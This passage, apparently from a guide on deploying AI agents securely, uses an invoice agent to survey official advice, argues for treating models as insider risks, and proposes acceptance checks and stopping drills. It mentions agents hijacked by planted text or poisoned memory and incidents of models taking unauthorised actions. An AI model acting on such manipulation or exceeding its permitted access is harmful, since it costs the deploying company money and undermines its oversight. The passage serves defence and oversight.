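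#### Workarounds and upkeep

If the approved agent refuses too much, an employee may paste supplier emails into a personal chatbot account, where the company can neither restrict nor record what happens. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, which suggests that people readily avoid controls that interrupt them. This evidence is only indirect, because those users changed a setting in the tool rather than switching to a forbidden tool.

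Staff may work around restrictions that get in their way, which is a good reason to prefer ones they rarely notice. Looking up an account number in the supplier's record doesn't interrupt staff the way approving every payment does. The company also needs to give employees a quick way to finish work that the restrictions block, because otherwise they will find their own.

Upkeep can also take a lot of work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and arranging outside reviews of systems with powerful access. They also warn that an outdated allow-list can give an agent more access than anyone intended. This is manageable for a company with one invoice agent but could be a serious burden for one with hundreds of general assistants. Some of the work has other benefits,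 such as when a check that payments go to the account on record also protects the company from a clerk's mistakes.

These objections are strongest against limits that interrupt frequent, harmless actions and much weaker against limits on payments to new accounts, which are rare and hard to reverse.

### What authorities and industry bodies advise

The strictest official advice comes from six cyber agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process, which may be safer than automating it with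 an agent.

Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent as the company first built it, and possibly any agent that handles payments or confidential prices. The agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature. That makes sense for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, for whom the guidance is partly written. An ordinary company with a firm cap on its losses could reasonably accept more risk in return for useful work.

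The UK's NCSC, which co-wrote that guidance, leaves more room for judgement in its own advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency published interim recommendations on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace these recommendations.

According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC advises organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then write down "red lines" that the agent must not cross. It recommends always running agents in a sandbox and blocking network connections by default where possible. It also sets out four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally.

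The NCSC also notes that during long tasks, software may drop an important constraint when it shortens a full context window. The operator may need to repeat critical instructions, but the NCSC warns against relying on them alone.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's view that agents are likely to bring significant benefits where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low risk. But Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that the NCSC considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

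In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US agency NIST, asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes CAISI's guidelines, then in development, as voluntary.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, has published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first, along with poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, which limits only an agent's permissions. Two invoice agents could have the same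 permissions, but one that queues a hundred payments before anyone checks them has more agency than one that stops for a check after each payment.

The Frontier Model Forum, which the AI industry supports, expects developers and the companies that deploy agents to share responsibility for security. Developers should work on making models resist prompt injection, and deployers should use sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring. The Forum recommends limits outside the model that manipulated text can't override, but it doubts that these alone can balance security and usefulness, so it also recommends detection with classifiers. AI developers gain when customers trust agents with more work, so it is significant that their own industry body doesn't consider detection enough.

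None of this advice is legally binding in itself, but existing law still applies when an agent does the work. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data, such as the names and contact details in a supplier mailbox, with security appropriate to the risk. A contract with a customer or insurer could also make some of the advice compulsory.

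### Treating models as insider risks

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published in October, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues for limiting agents however good their models become. He writes that engineers can trace a behaviour to a particular piece of code in traditional software, but not in current AI models. Yet companies give these models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. A supplier's assurances about its model don't relieve the company of responsibility for what the model does. Nadella concludes that companies should separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

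To do this, Nadella proposes treating every model as an insider risk, the term security teams use for the harm that someone with legitimate access could do. Any capable insider can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, so a model can be a risk without being malicious. Companies already manage this risk among staff by giving each person a separate identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

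Nadella accepts that models can help test and check one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model watching another. The controls on access and actions therefore have to be outside the model. Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task, and wants those affected to be told promptly when a system fails.

The comparison with employees is useful because it leads a company to consider what an insider could do, not just how trustworthy the insider seems. But it understates the danger in some ways. Fear of dismissal or prosecution can deter an employee but not an agent. Planted text that manipulates one agent may also manipulate a thousand others running on the same model, whereas employees differ from one another. Permissions that are safe for an experienced clerk can therefore be too broad for an agent, even one that makes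 fewer mistakes.

Nadella proposes dealing with shared weaknesses by using different models, so that no important outcome depends on only one. This should help, but Gray Swan built its benchmark partly from attacks that worked on several models, so the same attack may work on a second model too.

Microsoft sells identity and security software that companies could use to follow this advice. But the central argument doesn't depend on those products, and the NCSC also advises against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards.

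Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, sees the argument as a case for adopting agents carefully, not more slowly. A bank doesn't let an analyst sign for its treasury account merely because the analyst is brilliant. It keeps a register of who may approve what, and Neely suggests adding agents to it. The invoice agent's entry would state its payment limit and the manager who approved that limit.

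### Acceptance checks before the agent goes live

Several bodies have published principles for deploying agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility. A company can agree with such principles without changing anything, so it should turn them into checks that the agent can fail. Before the invoice agent goes live, the company should be able to show the following.

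| Check | Evidence for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A written explanation of why the job needs an agent, and which parts ordinary software could do |
| Reach | A dated map of its sources, private data and actions, based on the account's actual permissions |
| Worst case | The largest loss an attacker could cause with full control of its tools, and a named manager who accepts that risk |
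| Boundaries | A test in which every forbidden request sent directly to the tools fails, including a payment to an unknown account |
| Attacks | Results for each task against skilled testers who revise their attacks, including false invoices and pasted emails |
| Ordinary work | The share of genuine invoices it completes with all limits on, and the share it wrongly refuses |
| Approvals | A trial in which approvers see altered payment details among genuine requests |
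| Records | A test payment that somebody outside the project can trace to the source of each value |
| Stopping | A drill in which an employee halts the agent mid-task and no queued payment or email goes out afterwards |
| Recovery | A drill in which staff replace its credentials and restore its memory from a clean copy |

The software must pass the boundary test every time. If it is supposed to refuse every payment to an unknown account, one such payment means it has a fault. The company can accept some failures in the attack test, but if one successful attack could bankrupt the company, it should reduce what the agent can reach before launch.

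The stopping drill should cover not only the agent's own process but also its network access and its connection to the model, which Turner reports the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to cut quickly. The company should run the drill with the people who would be on duty in a real incident, including at night if the agent works then.

The company doesn't have to give the agent full autonomy as soon as it passes. The NCSC suggests running experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends after the controls have proved effective. This matters for the invoice agent because the accounts system pays its queue overnight, when nobody is watching. For the first month, the company could have an employee release each payment in the morning and record every correction. If the corrections are few and minor, the company could let the agent make small payments alone and raise the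 daily cap in steps.

The company should decide in advance which events would reverse these steps. For example, any payment to an account not on record could return the agent to morning releases until somebody finds the cause. A new model, tool or permission should also send the agent back through the relevant checks, since the earlier results came from a system the company no longer runs.
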